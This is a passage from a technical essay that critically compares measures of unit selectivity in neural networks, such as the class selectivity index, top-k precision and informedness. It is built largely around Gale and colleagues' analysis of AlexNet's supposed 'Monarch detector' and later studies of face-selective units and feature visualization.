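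Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because they often measure a neuron's response relative to a baseline. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* uses an index of the same form to measure selectivity for the orientation of striped patterns, and its responses can be negative. Of 26,186 cells, 663 had an index below 0 and 1,871 had one above 2. The researchers excluded these cells, almost 10% of the total, but kept those with values between 1 and 2, which are impossible when responses can't be negative.

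*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* uses a different fix, setting the index to 1 if a neuron's response is above baseline for faces and below baseline for houses. A neuron whose responses barely differ from baseline can then get the maximum score, although the study also required a statistically significant difference between the two responses.

### Units that are mostly silent

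A class mean combines how many images activate the unit with how strongly they do so:

class mean = share of the class that activates the unit × mean activation of those images.

If the unit's average activation on active images is the same in every class, that average cancels out of the index. The index becomes (p − q) / (p + q), where p is the share of preferred-class images that activate the unit and q is the share of all other images that do. It then depends only on how often the unit is active in each group. Gale and colleagues (2020) make the same point, noting that the proportion of zeros heavily influences the index, while top-k precision and localist selectivity depend on the most active images.

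The Monarch unit fc6.1199 shows roughly how large the effect is. It is active for 94% of the Monarch photographs and about 17% of the others. These shares alone would give an index of 0.69, compared with the unit's actual index of 0.92.

Rectification can therefore give a high index to a unit with only a weak preference. Suppose that, before rectification, a unit's sums are spread evenly between 1 and 11 for one class and between 0 and 10 for all other images. The two groups overlap almost completely. None of the sums is negative, so rectification changes nothing. The means are 6 and 5, and the index is 0.09.

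If the constant that the unit adds to its sum is 9 lower, only the sums that used to exceed 9 remain positive, the means fall to 0.2 and 0.05, and the index rises to 0.6. If the constant is 10 lower, only members of the class remain active and the index is 1. In all three versions, top-class selectivity is 10% and maximum informedness is 0.10.

The formula is undefined for a unit that never responds, because both means are zero and so is the denominator. Morcos and colleagues set the index of such a dead unit to 0, and Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding 0.0000001 to the denominator. But a unit that responds noticeably to only one image scores almost 1.

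### Picking the best of many classes

All the measures use the class that makes the unit look most selective. Some class will always score highest, even if the unit's activations are unrelated to class.

Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) showed in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* that random variation across stimuli pushes the expected value of a common orientation index above zero even when a neuron has no selectivity. The index is the response to the preferred orientation minus the response to the orientation at right angles to it, divided by the preferred response. They simulated a neuron with no preferred orientation and gave it random noise over ten trials per direction. The true value of the index was 0, but the measured value was 0.58, because the direction with the largest response was treated as preferred even though only noise had made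 it largest.

Averaging over more images reduces the noise, but units that are rarely active need a lot of images. In a dataset of 1,000 classes with 50 images each, a unit that gives the same activation to a random 1% of images, regardless of class, is active on an average of half an image per class. The class with the most active images will most likely have four, so its mean activation is eight times the average for the other classes, and the unit's index is about 0.78. With 720 images per class, roughly the average in Gale's data, the top class would have about 17 active images where 7 would be typical, for an index of about 0.4.

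Top-k precision is much less vulnerable to this. If the top 60 images were drawn at random from 1,000 equally sized classes, the most common class would usually have two of them, for a precision of about 3%.

A permutation test can show what scores chance alone can produce. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images, recomputes the score for the best class, and repeats this many times to see how often a shuffled score matches the real one. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding interpretable neurons, uses permutation tests for its own selectivity measure.

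Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, derived the chance level with a formula instead. They studied a network for tables of data, with patients' diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each unit, they scored how unusual its association with a concept was compared with other units' associations, and divided that by the unit's total over all concepts. If associations were random, the probability that a given concept's share reached at least s would be

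(1 − s)^(C − 1),

where C is the number of concepts. A share of 0.5 would turn up half the time with two concepts but only about once in a thousand times with eleven. They then adjusted this probability for the number of pairs of units and concepts they had searched.

In four prediction tasks, the pairs Knauer and Rodner picked out as best had selectivities of 0.73, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.30, but only the first two remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The pair with a selectivity of 0.53 had an adjusted p-value of 0.89. Knauer and Rodner caution that the formula assumes independent scores, an assumption that related diagnoses may violate.

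Such a test is easy to pass in a large dataset. With over 700,000 images, even a faint preference for Monarchs can be statistically significant, and significance doesn't measure how many Monarchs the unit misses.

### What the top 60 images leave out

Top-k precision cannot take account of more than k members of a class. Of 1,241 Monarchs, the top 60 can include at most

60 / 1,241 = 4.8%.

Zhou's group required a precision above 75%, or at least 46 of the 60 images, so a unit could pass with only 3.7% of the Monarchs among them. A unit that responds to 60 Monarchs and ignores the other 1,181 would score 100%, as would one that responds to all 1,241 and nothing else. So would a unit that responds to 60 Monarchs and, a little less strongly, to every teapot in the dataset. The score shows what the unit's highest activations mean, which may be useful if later layers react mainly to those, but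 it can't be extended to the rest of the class.

Small classes have the opposite problem, because even a unit that separates the class perfectly can get a low score. If a class has only 50 images, such a unit's top 60 images include all 50 and ten from other classes, so it scores 83%. With the top 100 images, it scores 50% and fails the 75% test.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by setting k to the number of test images per class, which was 1,000 in one dataset and 50 in another. Precision and recall then have the same denominator, so precision is also the share of the class's images that reach the top k. The choice is sensible, but it makes their precision scores hard to compare with those from a fixed top 60.

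### Rare classes

A unit can have excellent recall and specificity and still be wrong most of the time when it is active. Suppose a unit has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.95 for Monarchs, so that its informedness is 0.90. In Gale's set of 721,536 photographs, the counts above the threshold would be

hits = 0.95 × 1,241 ≈ 1,179

false alarms = 0.05 × 720,295 ≈ 36,015.

About 97% of the photographs above the threshold would not show a Monarch. The unit would need a specificity of 99.84% to have only as many false alarms as hits at the same recall.

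Non-members make up 97% of the items above the threshold partly because they outnumber members by 580 to 1 in the dataset. Exceeding the threshold is still strong evidence of membership by most standards, since members are 19 times as likely as non-members to do so (0.95 against 0.05). In a dataset of ten equal classes, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 68% instead of 3%.

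This affects the standard that Gale and colleagues suggest for a detector, that it have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The unit with 0.95 on both measures would meet this standard with ten equal classes but fail it badly on ImageNet. Precision is the right measure of what the unit's activity means in one particular collection of images. But ImageNet's mix of 1,000 categories is an arbitrary choice, so a precision measured there may not hold for other collections.

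### One intruder among many

The intruder unit in the first table fails the localist test because of one image in 1,000. Its top-class selectivity also falls from 100% to 1%, because the intruder ranks highest and the measure therefore uses the intruder's class. Recall at 95% precision is still 100% if the researcher computes it for the original class, because the threshold can include all 100 members and the intruder, which is only 1% of the images above it.

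The more images are tested, the more likely it is that some non-member will activate the unit more strongly than some members do. Suppose that the activations of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, with means six standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the means puts 99.87% of each group on the correct side, so informedness is 0.997. But the strongest of 720,295 non-members will typically be about 4.8 standard deviations above the non-members' mean. About 12% of the members fall below that point, so the unit is far from localist.

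For a class the size of the Monarchs, the means would have to be about eight standard deviations apart for the unit to pass. With 100 members and 900 non-members, a little under six would typically be enough. The same unit could therefore qualify as a grandmother unit in a small experiment but fail once the researcher adds more images of the same kind. Even AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches, which is trained to be selective, fails the test because of a few images.

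### Coarse and fine labels

Every score that uses classes also depends on how the dataset defines them. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 100 of which are dog breeds. By the formula above, its index is 0.82, and its maximum informedness is 0.90. Perhaps three of its top 60 images would come from the most common breed, so its precision is about 5%. Its top-class selectivity is close to the minimum. Replacing the 100 breed labels with the single label "dog" raises all four scores to their maximum.

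*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines another score, also called a class selectivity index, that uses the labels of the images that activate a unit most, weighted by their activations. It is 1 when a single class dominates and 0 when every image belongs to a different class. If each of the dog unit's top images showed a different breed, the score would be 0, the same as for a unit whose top images had nothing in common.

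Finer labels lower some scores much more than others. If we split the Monarchs into equal groups of males and females, a unit that was perfectly selective for Monarchs and doesn't distinguish the sexes still has an index of 0.998 and an informedness of 0.999. But its top-60 precision drops to a little over half, and it would no longer count as a detector. Its top-class selectivity falls to a fraction of a percent, because the run at the top ends as soon as a male follows a female or the reverse.

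When Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, they pooled ImageNet's school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses into one class. This made high precision easier to reach. A unit that responded equally to all three kinds would have a precision well under 50% with separate labels and up to 100% with the pooled one.

The number of labels can affect a unit's score even if the unit's own class stays the same. Knauer and Rodner divide by a total over all concepts, so their score tends to rise when the list gets shorter, and *ConceptTracer* warns of the same effect. A concept missing from the list can't lower the score, however strongly the unit responds to it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) provides formal tests of how measures behave when labels are missing or extra labels are present.

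## The measures compared on the same units in image classifiers

Trained networks may not contain units like the constructed ones in the arithmetic, so the measures also need to be compared on real units. Gale and colleagues did this by computing the measures for the same units of AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 233 filters in conv5 (91% of the layer), 2,738 units in fc6 (67%) and 2,239 units in fc7 (55%). They picked the units at random and didn't have time to record the rest.

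Their 2019 and 2020 papers both use these recordings, so the AlexNet results in the second paper are not an independent replication of the first. The second paper also adds measures and networks.

### Averages and extremes in AlexNet

None of the 5,210 hidden units sampled was localist, and testing the rest would be unlikely to change this result much. If fc7 had contained four localist units, a random sample of its units as large as the one tested would have missed all four only about 4% of the time.

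The graded measures disagree widely. The table shows the averages that Gale and colleagues published in 2019.

| Layer | Top-class selectivity | Top-100 precision | Class selectivity index | Index for the second-best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| fc6 | below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.844 | 0.821 |
| fc7 | below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.848 | 0.831 |

A class has 722 photographs on average, so a top-class selectivity of 0.25% amounts to fewer than two photographs. In a typical hidden unit, the unbroken run of photographs from one class at the top of the ranking is very short.

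Top-100 precision makes units look more selective. If a unit's activations were unrelated to class, the most common class would usually fill about two of the top 100 places. In AlexNet it fills 10 to 15. The strongest activations therefore depend on class, though the average unit falls far below the 75% that Zhou's group required.

By this index, most units in fc6 and fc7 are highly selective. An index of 0.844 means that the preferred class's mean is nearly twelve times that of the rest. But the second-best class scores almost as high. Converting the table's averages back into ratios puts the second class's mean at about 93% of the first's in conv5, 86% in fc6 and 89% in fc7. The conversion is rough because it starts from averages over many units, but it suggests that real units often resemble the constructed unit that responds to many classes, and that their index is high because they don't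 respond to most of the others.

Counting units above a cutoff exaggerates the disagreement between the measures. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units (66%) have an index above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6%) have a top-60 precision above 0.9, so two researchers counting "highly selective units" in this layer could differ by a factor of about 100 if they used different measures.

The two scores also rank the units differently. Gale and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.38 between them. Part of the reason may be that most fully connected units score close to the maximum on the index and low on precision, which leaves little variation to correlate. Martin (2021), who also co-wrote both AlexNet papers, compared four measures in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, using many small networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and measurements of iris flowers. He found the same problem,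 with each measure bunching units at the bottom or the top of its scale. Two of the measures also gave inflated scores to units that were rarely active. Martin concluded that none of the four could represent the full range of selectivity among the units, but he considered maximum informedness the most reliable.

The two measures conflict on unit fc7.31, which has an index of 0.94 but a precision of 0.11. Its mean activation for its preferred class is about 32 times its mean for the rest, yet no single class accounts for more than about one in nine of its strongest activations. A unit that responded equally to 32 of the 1,000 classes and to no others would have the same index.

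For fc7.0, the measures even give different classes. Its index is 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so its average activation for chainsaws is about 97% of its average for maypoles. But the most common class among its top 100 photographs is orangutans, with a precision of 14%. The 2019 paper gives the unit's top-class selectivity as .001%, which can't be right, because a class would need 100,000 photographs for one of them to be 0.001% of it. The figure is probably a proportion of 0.001, or one photograph in about a thousand.

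### The supposed Monarch detector

The main example in both papers is unit fc6.1199. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which gives it a top-60 precision of 0.98. It has an index of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82, but its top-class selectivity is under 5%. Its top-100 precision of 95% is the highest that Gale's group found in fc6, but those 95 images are only 7.7% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset.

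Gale and colleagues argue that calling this unit a Monarch detector is misleading. Monarchs appear over the whole range of its activations. The unit does not respond strongly to most of them, and its most common activation for Monarchs is zero. Gale and colleagues also show photographs that produce zero, average and maximum activation, and a person can recognize a Monarch in all of them.

The point about the most common activation is weak because positive activations rarely repeat exactly, so zero will be the most common value for almost any rectified unit that sometimes outputs zero. This unit's activation is zero for only 72 Monarch images (5.8%) and positive for the rest.

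Whether the unit responds "strongly" to most Monarchs depends on the comparison. Their mean activation is 39.2, less than half the maximum of 95. But an index of 0.92 implies a mean of only about 1.6 for all other photographs, so the unit responds about 24 times as strongly to the average Monarch as to the average photograph of something else. Monarchs still supply only about 4% of the unit's total activation because there are so many other photographs.

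The unit passed nothing on to the next layer for the 72 Monarchs at zero, yet AlexNet recognized all of them, since the dataset includes only photographs it classified correctly. Other units must have carried enough information to identify them. This is good evidence that AlexNet's representation of Monarchs is at least partly distributed, and obtaining it doesn't require silencing the unit and measuring the effect.

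### How output units score

Gale and colleagues consider the best recall at perfect precision in AlexNet's hidden layers, 8%, too low for an object detector. Their own measurements of the output layer make this hard to accept without qualification. Output units are a useful benchmark because researchers know what each one is supposed to represent, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses them to compare measures.

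In 2019 Gale and colleagues analysed 911 units in fc8, AlexNet's output layer. The units' top-class selectivity averaged only about 5%, and one of the best, the goldfinch unit fc8.11, reached 8.4%. So the best hidden unit does about as well on this measure as one of the best output units, and the Monarch unit may not be far below the average output unit.

In the jitterplots, almost all goldfinch photographs have a fairly high activation on fc8.11, higher than most other photographs, whereas Monarchs on fc6.1199 are spread all the way down to zero. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that top-class selectivity doesn't capture this difference. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a good detector, and their case against hidden units has to rest on the measures that use the whole ranking.

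Scores rise sharply after the last step of the network, which Gale and colleagues call the prob layer. This step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 activations for a photograph into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(activation of unit i) / sum of exp(activation) over all units.

With the softmax applied, the goldfinch unit's top-class selectivity rises from 8.4% to 95.2%, and the average over 954 units is about 80%. The softmax helps because it compares the classes within each photograph. Another bird may activate the goldfinch unit strongly, but if it activates the unit for its own class even more, the goldfinch probability is low.

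Using only correctly classified photographs raises these scores further. If AlexNet correctly labels a photograph as something other than a goldfinch, another class has a higher probability, so the goldfinch probability must be below 0.5. Any goldfinch photograph with a goldfinch probability above 0.5 therefore ranks higher than every photograph of anything else. Only goldfinch photographs with a probability below 0.5 can overlap with other classes.

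Even with this advantage, the goldfinch unit is not localist, because a few goldfinch photographs activate it less than a few photographs from other classes do. The test is strict, and few units in the prob layer pass it, but the 2019 paper contradicts itself about how many. It first reports that 10% of the units are localist, which would be about 95 of the 954. A few paragraphs later, and again in the discussion, it reports that none are.

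### The "false alarm rate" of over 99%

Much of the 2020 paper's argument depends on its counts of hits and errors. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for a unit with an informedness of 0.91, at the threshold that maximizes informedness. But the unit can respond to at most 9% of the photographs outside its class, because informedness is recall minus the true false-alarm rate, and recall can't exceed 1. The reported figure therefore can't be the share of those photographs that the unit responds to.

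The Monarch unit has an informedness of 0.82, so by the same argument its false-alarm rate is at most 0.18. But 72 Monarch photographs have an activation of zero, so any threshold above zero has a recall of at most 0.942, which lowers the limit on the false-alarm rate to about 0.12.

The definition in Gale and colleagues' methods section seems to describe the true false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity they report separately. But the published value makes sense only as the false discovery proportion.

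Even as a false discovery proportion, a value above 99% looks doubtful. If the unit's class is as large as the Monarch class, a false-alarm rate of 0.09 gives at most about 64,800 false alarms. With a recall of 1, there are 1,241 hits, so the false discovery proportion can't be more than

64,800 / (64,800 + 1,241) ≈ 98%.

For a class of average size, the limit is 98.9%. The value can exceed 99% only if the class has fewer than about 655 correctly classified photographs. Some classes are that small, so the figure could be correct, but only in or very near the worst case.

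This correction changes how to read the 2020 paper's abstract, which describes the most selective units as having "a poor hit-rate or a high false-alarm rate (or both)". At its best threshold, the Monarch unit catches at least 82% of Monarchs and responds to no more than 12% of everything else. In a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, at least 88% of the photographs above the threshold would be Monarchs, which most psychologists would call decent detection.

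Three parts of the conclusion still hold. The sample contains no localist hidden units. High scores for top-k precision and the index do not show that a unit responds to most of a class or only to that class. And in ImageNet itself, a unit with a threshold low enough to respond to most of a class will usually respond to far more photographs of other things than of that class. For the Monarch unit, false alarms outnumber hits once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 0.17%.

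The unit has high precision but very low recall on the top 60 photographs, and high recall but lower precision at the threshold that maximizes informedness. Its performance between these thresholds is less clear. A precision-recall curve over all thresholds would show whether both measures exceed 50% at some point, as Gale and colleagues suggest for a detector.

### "Bus detectors" in two other networks

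AlexNet might be a poor place to look for object detectors, so Gale and colleagues also examined units from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two deeper image classifiers from 2014. Versions of these networks had been trained on ImageNet or on Places-365, a collection of over two million photographs of scenes such as kitchens and forests. Gale and colleagues chose a few units that earlier work had rated highly selective using Network Dissection, including several labelled as bus detectors, and measured how well the units separated photographs of buses from the rest.

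Gale's group again found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates. This result is more persuasive because the units were supposed to be among the best detectors available. The group also made the test somewhat easier by pooling ImageNet's three bus classes.

The false alarms again need careful interpretation because buses are rare. Three classes out of 1,000 make up only about 0.3% of the photographs if the classes are of similar size, so a unit that detected 90% of the buses would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.27% for its hits to outnumber its false alarms. Rarity does not affect the hit rate, so the poor hit rates are stronger evidence, although they also depend on the threshold.

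These results don't contradict the scores from Network Dissection. A filter can pass that lenient test by responding to rows of windows on some buses, even if it also responds to rows of windows on trains. Gale and colleagues used a much harder test, asking whether one can tell from the filter's activation that a photograph contains a bus. The name "bus detector" is misleading because it can lead readers to expect that a filter that has passed only the easier test would also pass the harder one.

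### Whether the comparison is fair to the units

The most serious objection is that a unit may encode a feature that isn't a class. If fc6.1199 responds to open orange wings with black veins, then under the class labels a Monarch with closed wings would count as a miss, and a similar pattern on another species would count as a false alarm. ImageNet has no label for the wing pattern, so the measurements can't rule this out.

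If this objection is right, the unit is selective for the wing pattern but still isn't a Monarch detector, and Gale's group set out to test the claim that units are object detectors. Showing that the unit detects the wing pattern would also require labelling the pattern in a large set of photographs and counting the misses and false alarms. Choosing a feature by looking only at the top 60 photographs has the same weakness as choosing a class that way.

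Zhou's raters judged concepts, while Gale and colleagues counted output classes, which give low scores to units with broader themes. The average precisions of 10% to 15% therefore don't show that Zhou's group overestimated the number of units with a common theme. The difference matters much less for the Monarch unit, which easily passes the 75% test even with output classes. That unit shows that high precision can coexist with a recall of 5%. The raters' method would also miss the low recall, because they too saw only the top 60 images.

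Some units also encode several things at different levels of activation. Martin cites a unit that Berkeley and colleagues described in 1995, in a network trained on logic problems. Its activations fell into four separate bands. One band contained only problems with "or", another only "if... then" problems, and a third only "not both... and" problems. The unit was silent for the fourth group, which had no common feature. A measure that compares one class with all the others would show only that this unit is selective for the problems in the highest band. A unit that is active for everything except one class can also be informative about that class, and Martin computed separate scores for such "OFF" units.

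Part of the dispute is about the word "detector". Zhou and colleagues defined it only by their scores and did not claim that their detectors differed in kind from less selective units. Martin thinks they used it as shorthand for the most selective units in a network. He argues that the word still suggests good detection, meaning that a bus detector should respond strongly to images with buses and weakly to other images. In neuroscience, the word has long meant a single cell that represents a significant event and triggers a response.

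Martin criticizes both sides for changing their cutoffs. Zhou's group required a precision above 75% in 2015 and an IoU above 0.04 in 2017, and there is no way to convert between the two. Bowers and his coauthors used a graded score that is above zero only when a class is completely separated from the rest, but their cutoff for calling a unit localist was 0.5 in 2014, 0.1 in 2016 and 0.3 in 2017. A count of "detectors" or "localist units" therefore means little without the cutoff, even when one group produced all the counts. Martin prefers to treat selectivity as a matter of degree, and points out that counting only the units above a cutoff can hide changes in the units below it.

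Finally, the comparison used only the photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, a little over half of the dataset, which probably makes hidden units look more selective. If a unit helps the network recognize Monarchs, the Monarchs that the network missed are likely to have activated the unit only weakly, so leaving them out raises the recall. Photographs that the network mistook for Monarchs are likely to have activated the unit, so leaving them out removes false alarms. Most of the photographs also came from AlexNet's training set, and its responses to these may be cleaner than its responses to new photographs.

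The selection also changes the sizes of the classes. AlexNet is good at recognizing Monarchs, so the dataset has 1,241 photographs of them, 1.7 times the average for a class, which makes it easier for Monarchs to fill the top 60 places. These effects mostly make the units look more selective, so including the other photographs would probably strengthen the finding that no unit is localist, though the exact scores could change in ways that are hard to predict.

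### Four ways to find face-selective units

The results so far come from one research group with a stake in the debate, and mostly from one network. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, ran an independent comparison with measures from neuroscience. They used a version of VGG-16 already trained to recognize both individual faces and categories of objects. They chose it because silencing a particular set of its filters impairs face recognition but largely spares object recognition, which provides some evidence, independent of the selectivity measures, about which filters matter for faces.

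They showed the network a set of pictures that neuroscientists use to locate category-selective areas of the brain. They scored whole filters, which they call kernels, and each position in a filter's activation map separately. For whole filters, they combined the positions by taking the mean, the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They applied four criteria for face selectivity.

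- The face selectivity index compares the average response to faces with the average response to other pictures. The cutoff was 0.3, which Lado and Dobs describe as a response at least twice as strong to faces. If the index has the same form as the class selectivity index, 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of 1.86.
- The d-prime measure divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the responses. The cutoff was 0.65.
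- The Wilcoxon rank-sum test checks whether responses to faces rank significantly higher than responses to the other classes. The cutoff was p < 0.001.
- The t-test criterion compares faces with each of the other categories in turn. An element had to pass every comparison at p < 0.05, after a correction for the number of tests.

The index classified up to 20% of single positions as face-selective, depending on the layer, while none of the other three criteria classified more than 3%. D-prime classified the most whole filters as selective, up to 35%. Averaging over positions produced fewer selective filters than taking the maximum or the L2 norm. Only the index showed a clear increase in selectivity from the early layers to the late ones, so a researcher who used any of the other three might not have concluded that face selectivity increases with depth.

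Lado and Dobs don't explain why the most generous measure changes, but the formulas suggest a reason. Suppose a single position is usually silent, averaging 0.3 for faces and 0.1 for other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1. Its index is 0.5, which passes, but its d-prime is only 0.2. A filter that combines many positions might average 11 for faces and 10 for other pictures, with the same standard deviation. Its d-prime is 1, which passes easily, but its index is less than 0.05. The index is high when one average is several times the other, even if both are tiny. D-prime depends on how large the difference is relative to the standard deviation, so it can be high even when the difference is small compared with the averages.

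Another weakness of the two significance tests is that their results depend on how many pictures the researcher uses. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2020) re-analyzed an earlier study that had reported units selective for the number of objects in a picture, in a network trained only to recognize objects. It found that the number of such units depended strongly on the sample size, and with larger samples there were none. The original criterion probably required a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the picture's other properties, and with enough pictures those other effects become significant too. The same network with random weights also had many "number-selective" units at the original sample size.

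Lado and Dobs then compared the scores with the damage from silencing each filter in the last convolutional layer. The face selectivity index came closest to the ranking by damage, with a correlation of −0.29. The sign is probably negative because they correlated rank positions from one method with raw values from the other, not because more selective filters mattered less. If the most important filter has rank 1, low rank numbers go with high selectivity values when the methods agree. This would fit their description of the result as the best match among the four. The match is weak either way, since a correlation of this size accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The other three measures resembled one another, but not the index or the ranking by damage.

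In a last test, Lado and Dobs used each of the four measures to choose 96 filters, then trained a simple linear classifier on each set's activations to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was very similar across the four sets.

They infer that the measures pick up comparable information about the task. That may be true, but the test is a poor way to choose between measures of face selectivity. A filter that responds identically to all faces and to nothing else would be perfectly face-selective but useless for telling two people apart. It's also possible that almost any 96 filters from this layer would do about as well, because identity information is spread over many of them. Comparing the four sets with 96 filters chosen at random would help separate these explanations.

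From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed with one another more in the trained network than in one with random weights. Their agreement increased with depth only after training. Strongly selective units tend to score well on several measures, and training presumably produces more of them.

### More recent comparisons

Newer methods for labelling units often report more than one score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes labels for units and then tests each label on images generated to match it. It reports the unit's average activation on those images, but this average doesn't measure specificity, because a unit may respond strongly to many descriptions. The method therefore also reports an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image generated for the label activates the unit more than a randomly chosen other image does.

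An AUC uses the whole ranking and doesn't depend on how rare the label is, so it is lenient in the same way as maximum informedness. A unit that responded equally to 53 of 1,000 classes and to nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.97 for any one of those classes, counting ties as half.

Measures also disagree in language models. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for units in BERT, a language model, that distinguish human-written text from AI-generated text. One method picks each unit whose own AUC is above 0.7 or below 0.3, provided the difference is statistically significant. The other trains a classifier on all the units at once, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and picks the units whose weights remain nonzero. The number of units picked by both methods, divided by the number picked by at least one, was only 0.05 to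 0.19.

The low overlap is partly due to the selections' unequal sizes. For text from four of the AI models, the classifier kept 58 to 74 units and the AUC method picked 238 to 784. When one selection is 4 to 13 times as large as the other, the overlap can't exceed about 0.25 to 0.08, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The methods also have different purposes, so if ten units carry the same information, the AUC method will pick all ten, while the classifier may keep only one.

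The larger gap in the evidence concerns newer image networks. AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are all more than ten years old, and average scores for their units may not carry over to current models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion. They searched for "Rosetta Neurons", units with similar activation patterns in separately trained models. Two units counted as a pair only if each was the other's closest match, measured by the correlation of their activations over the same inputs.

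In larger models these shared units became more selective, while the other units, a growing majority, remained less selective. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Across the vision models, which ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 units, the number of shared units would grow by a factor of about four to seven, and their share of the network would fall by more than half. Average selectivity over all units, as reported for AlexNet, could therefore stay low or fall in a larger network while a minority of its units became much more selective.

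## What people see in images made to activate a unit

Gale and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic test of whether people can interpret the images that activation maximization produces, ten years after the method was introduced. They used AlexNet, so people's answers can be compared with the numerical scores for the same network.

### The experiment on AlexNet

Gale and colleagues arranged the 100 images for each unit in a ten-by-ten panel. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 filters of conv5, a random half of fc6 (2,048 units) and 995 of the 1,000 output units in fc8 (they left out the other five by mistake). They split the panels into 64 lists of 51 or 52, and five or six people judged each list, for a total of 333 raters and about 17,000 judgements.

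The raters had to say whether they could "identify multiple examples of an everyday object, place or animal" in a panel. If they said yes, they named it in simple terms, such as "fish" instead of "goldfish". They learned from training examples to answer no when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

Gale and colleagues analysed the names only for units where at least 80% of the raters said yes, meaning at least four out of five or five out of six. (They write "over 80%" in their text, which would exclude four out of five, but "at least" in their tables.) The last three columns of the table cover only these units.

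| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement among raters on the name | Name matches the most activating photograph | Name matches the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The hidden-layer percentages amount to about 11 filters in conv5 and 63 units in fc6. If raters had said yes to a random 21% of panels, about 1% of the panels would have passed, so most of the agreement isn't due to chance.

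The low pass rates in Gale's experiment are partly due to the question raters were asked. About 60% of units passed Zhou and colleagues' test with real photographs, but raters in that test could name a colour or texture as the theme, whereas a filter for stripes counts as unreadable in Gale's experiment. Gale's question was lenient in another way, since a rater could say yes to a panel with a handful of dogs among 90 images of other things.

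The output layer gives a rough idea of how many selective units the test misses. Every output unit is trained to respond to a single class, yet about 40% of them failed the test. No rater who saw the panel for fc8.865, the toy shop unit, found a common object in it. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a unit isn't selective.

### Dogs, a retriever and a monitor

A readable panel is also weak evidence, at least in the hidden layers. The name raters gave a panel there usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most, even though Gale and colleagues accepted loose matches, such as "beer", "glass" and "drink" for ImageNet's "wine glass".

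The raters agreed that the images for filter conv5.183 showed dogs, and the photograph that activated the filter most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest class selectivity index was "monitor", as in a computer screen.

These results can be consistent. Suppose 5% of dog photographs activate a filter at 100 and the rest don't activate it at all, while every photograph of a monitor activates it at 20. The mean is 5 for dogs and 20 for monitors, so monitors score highest on the index. The most activating photograph shows a dog, and activation maximization will probably produce dogs too. The real activations of conv5.183 may differ, but this is one way to get the same three results. Neither "dog detector" nor "monitor detector" would describe such a filter well.

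The 34.1% match for conv5 is very uncertain because it comes from about 11 filters. Its standard error is 14.4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 63%. The measure also compares the raters' name with a single photograph, so one odd photograph at the top of the ranking is enough to produce a mismatch. Comparing the name with the top 60 photographs would have been fairer.

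Gale and colleagues add that most of the hidden units with readable images had a top-class selectivity well below 1%, so a readable image doesn't guarantee a high score. The two could still be related, because the average for all hidden units was below 0.25%, and a readable unit at 0.8% would be well above that. Settling this would require comparing readable and unreadable units in the same layer.

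### What a readable picture leaves out

According to *Don't trust your eyes*, synthetic images usually activate a unit much more than natural images do, so they show an even more extreme part of the unit's range than the top 60 photographs. If a synthetic image shows a Monarch butterfly, we still don't know whether an ordinary photograph of a Monarch activates the unit, or which photographs activate it moderately.

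The unit may also prefer inputs that the picture doesn't show. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that a supposed face detector also responded to house windows. Making 100 images reveals such inputs only if some of the searches produce them.

The generator's prior can also produce a recognizable dog for a unit that has only a vague preference for something furry. Methods without a generator have a similar problem, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that their hand-designed constraints "may introduce external biases". In Gale's experiment, this bias should have made panels easier to read, so it can't explain why so few hidden units passed.

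### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

People can agree on a name for a unit and still be wrong, so a more direct test is whether the pictures help them predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on hidden filters of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They made their synthetic images with a popular method from Olah and colleagues (2017).

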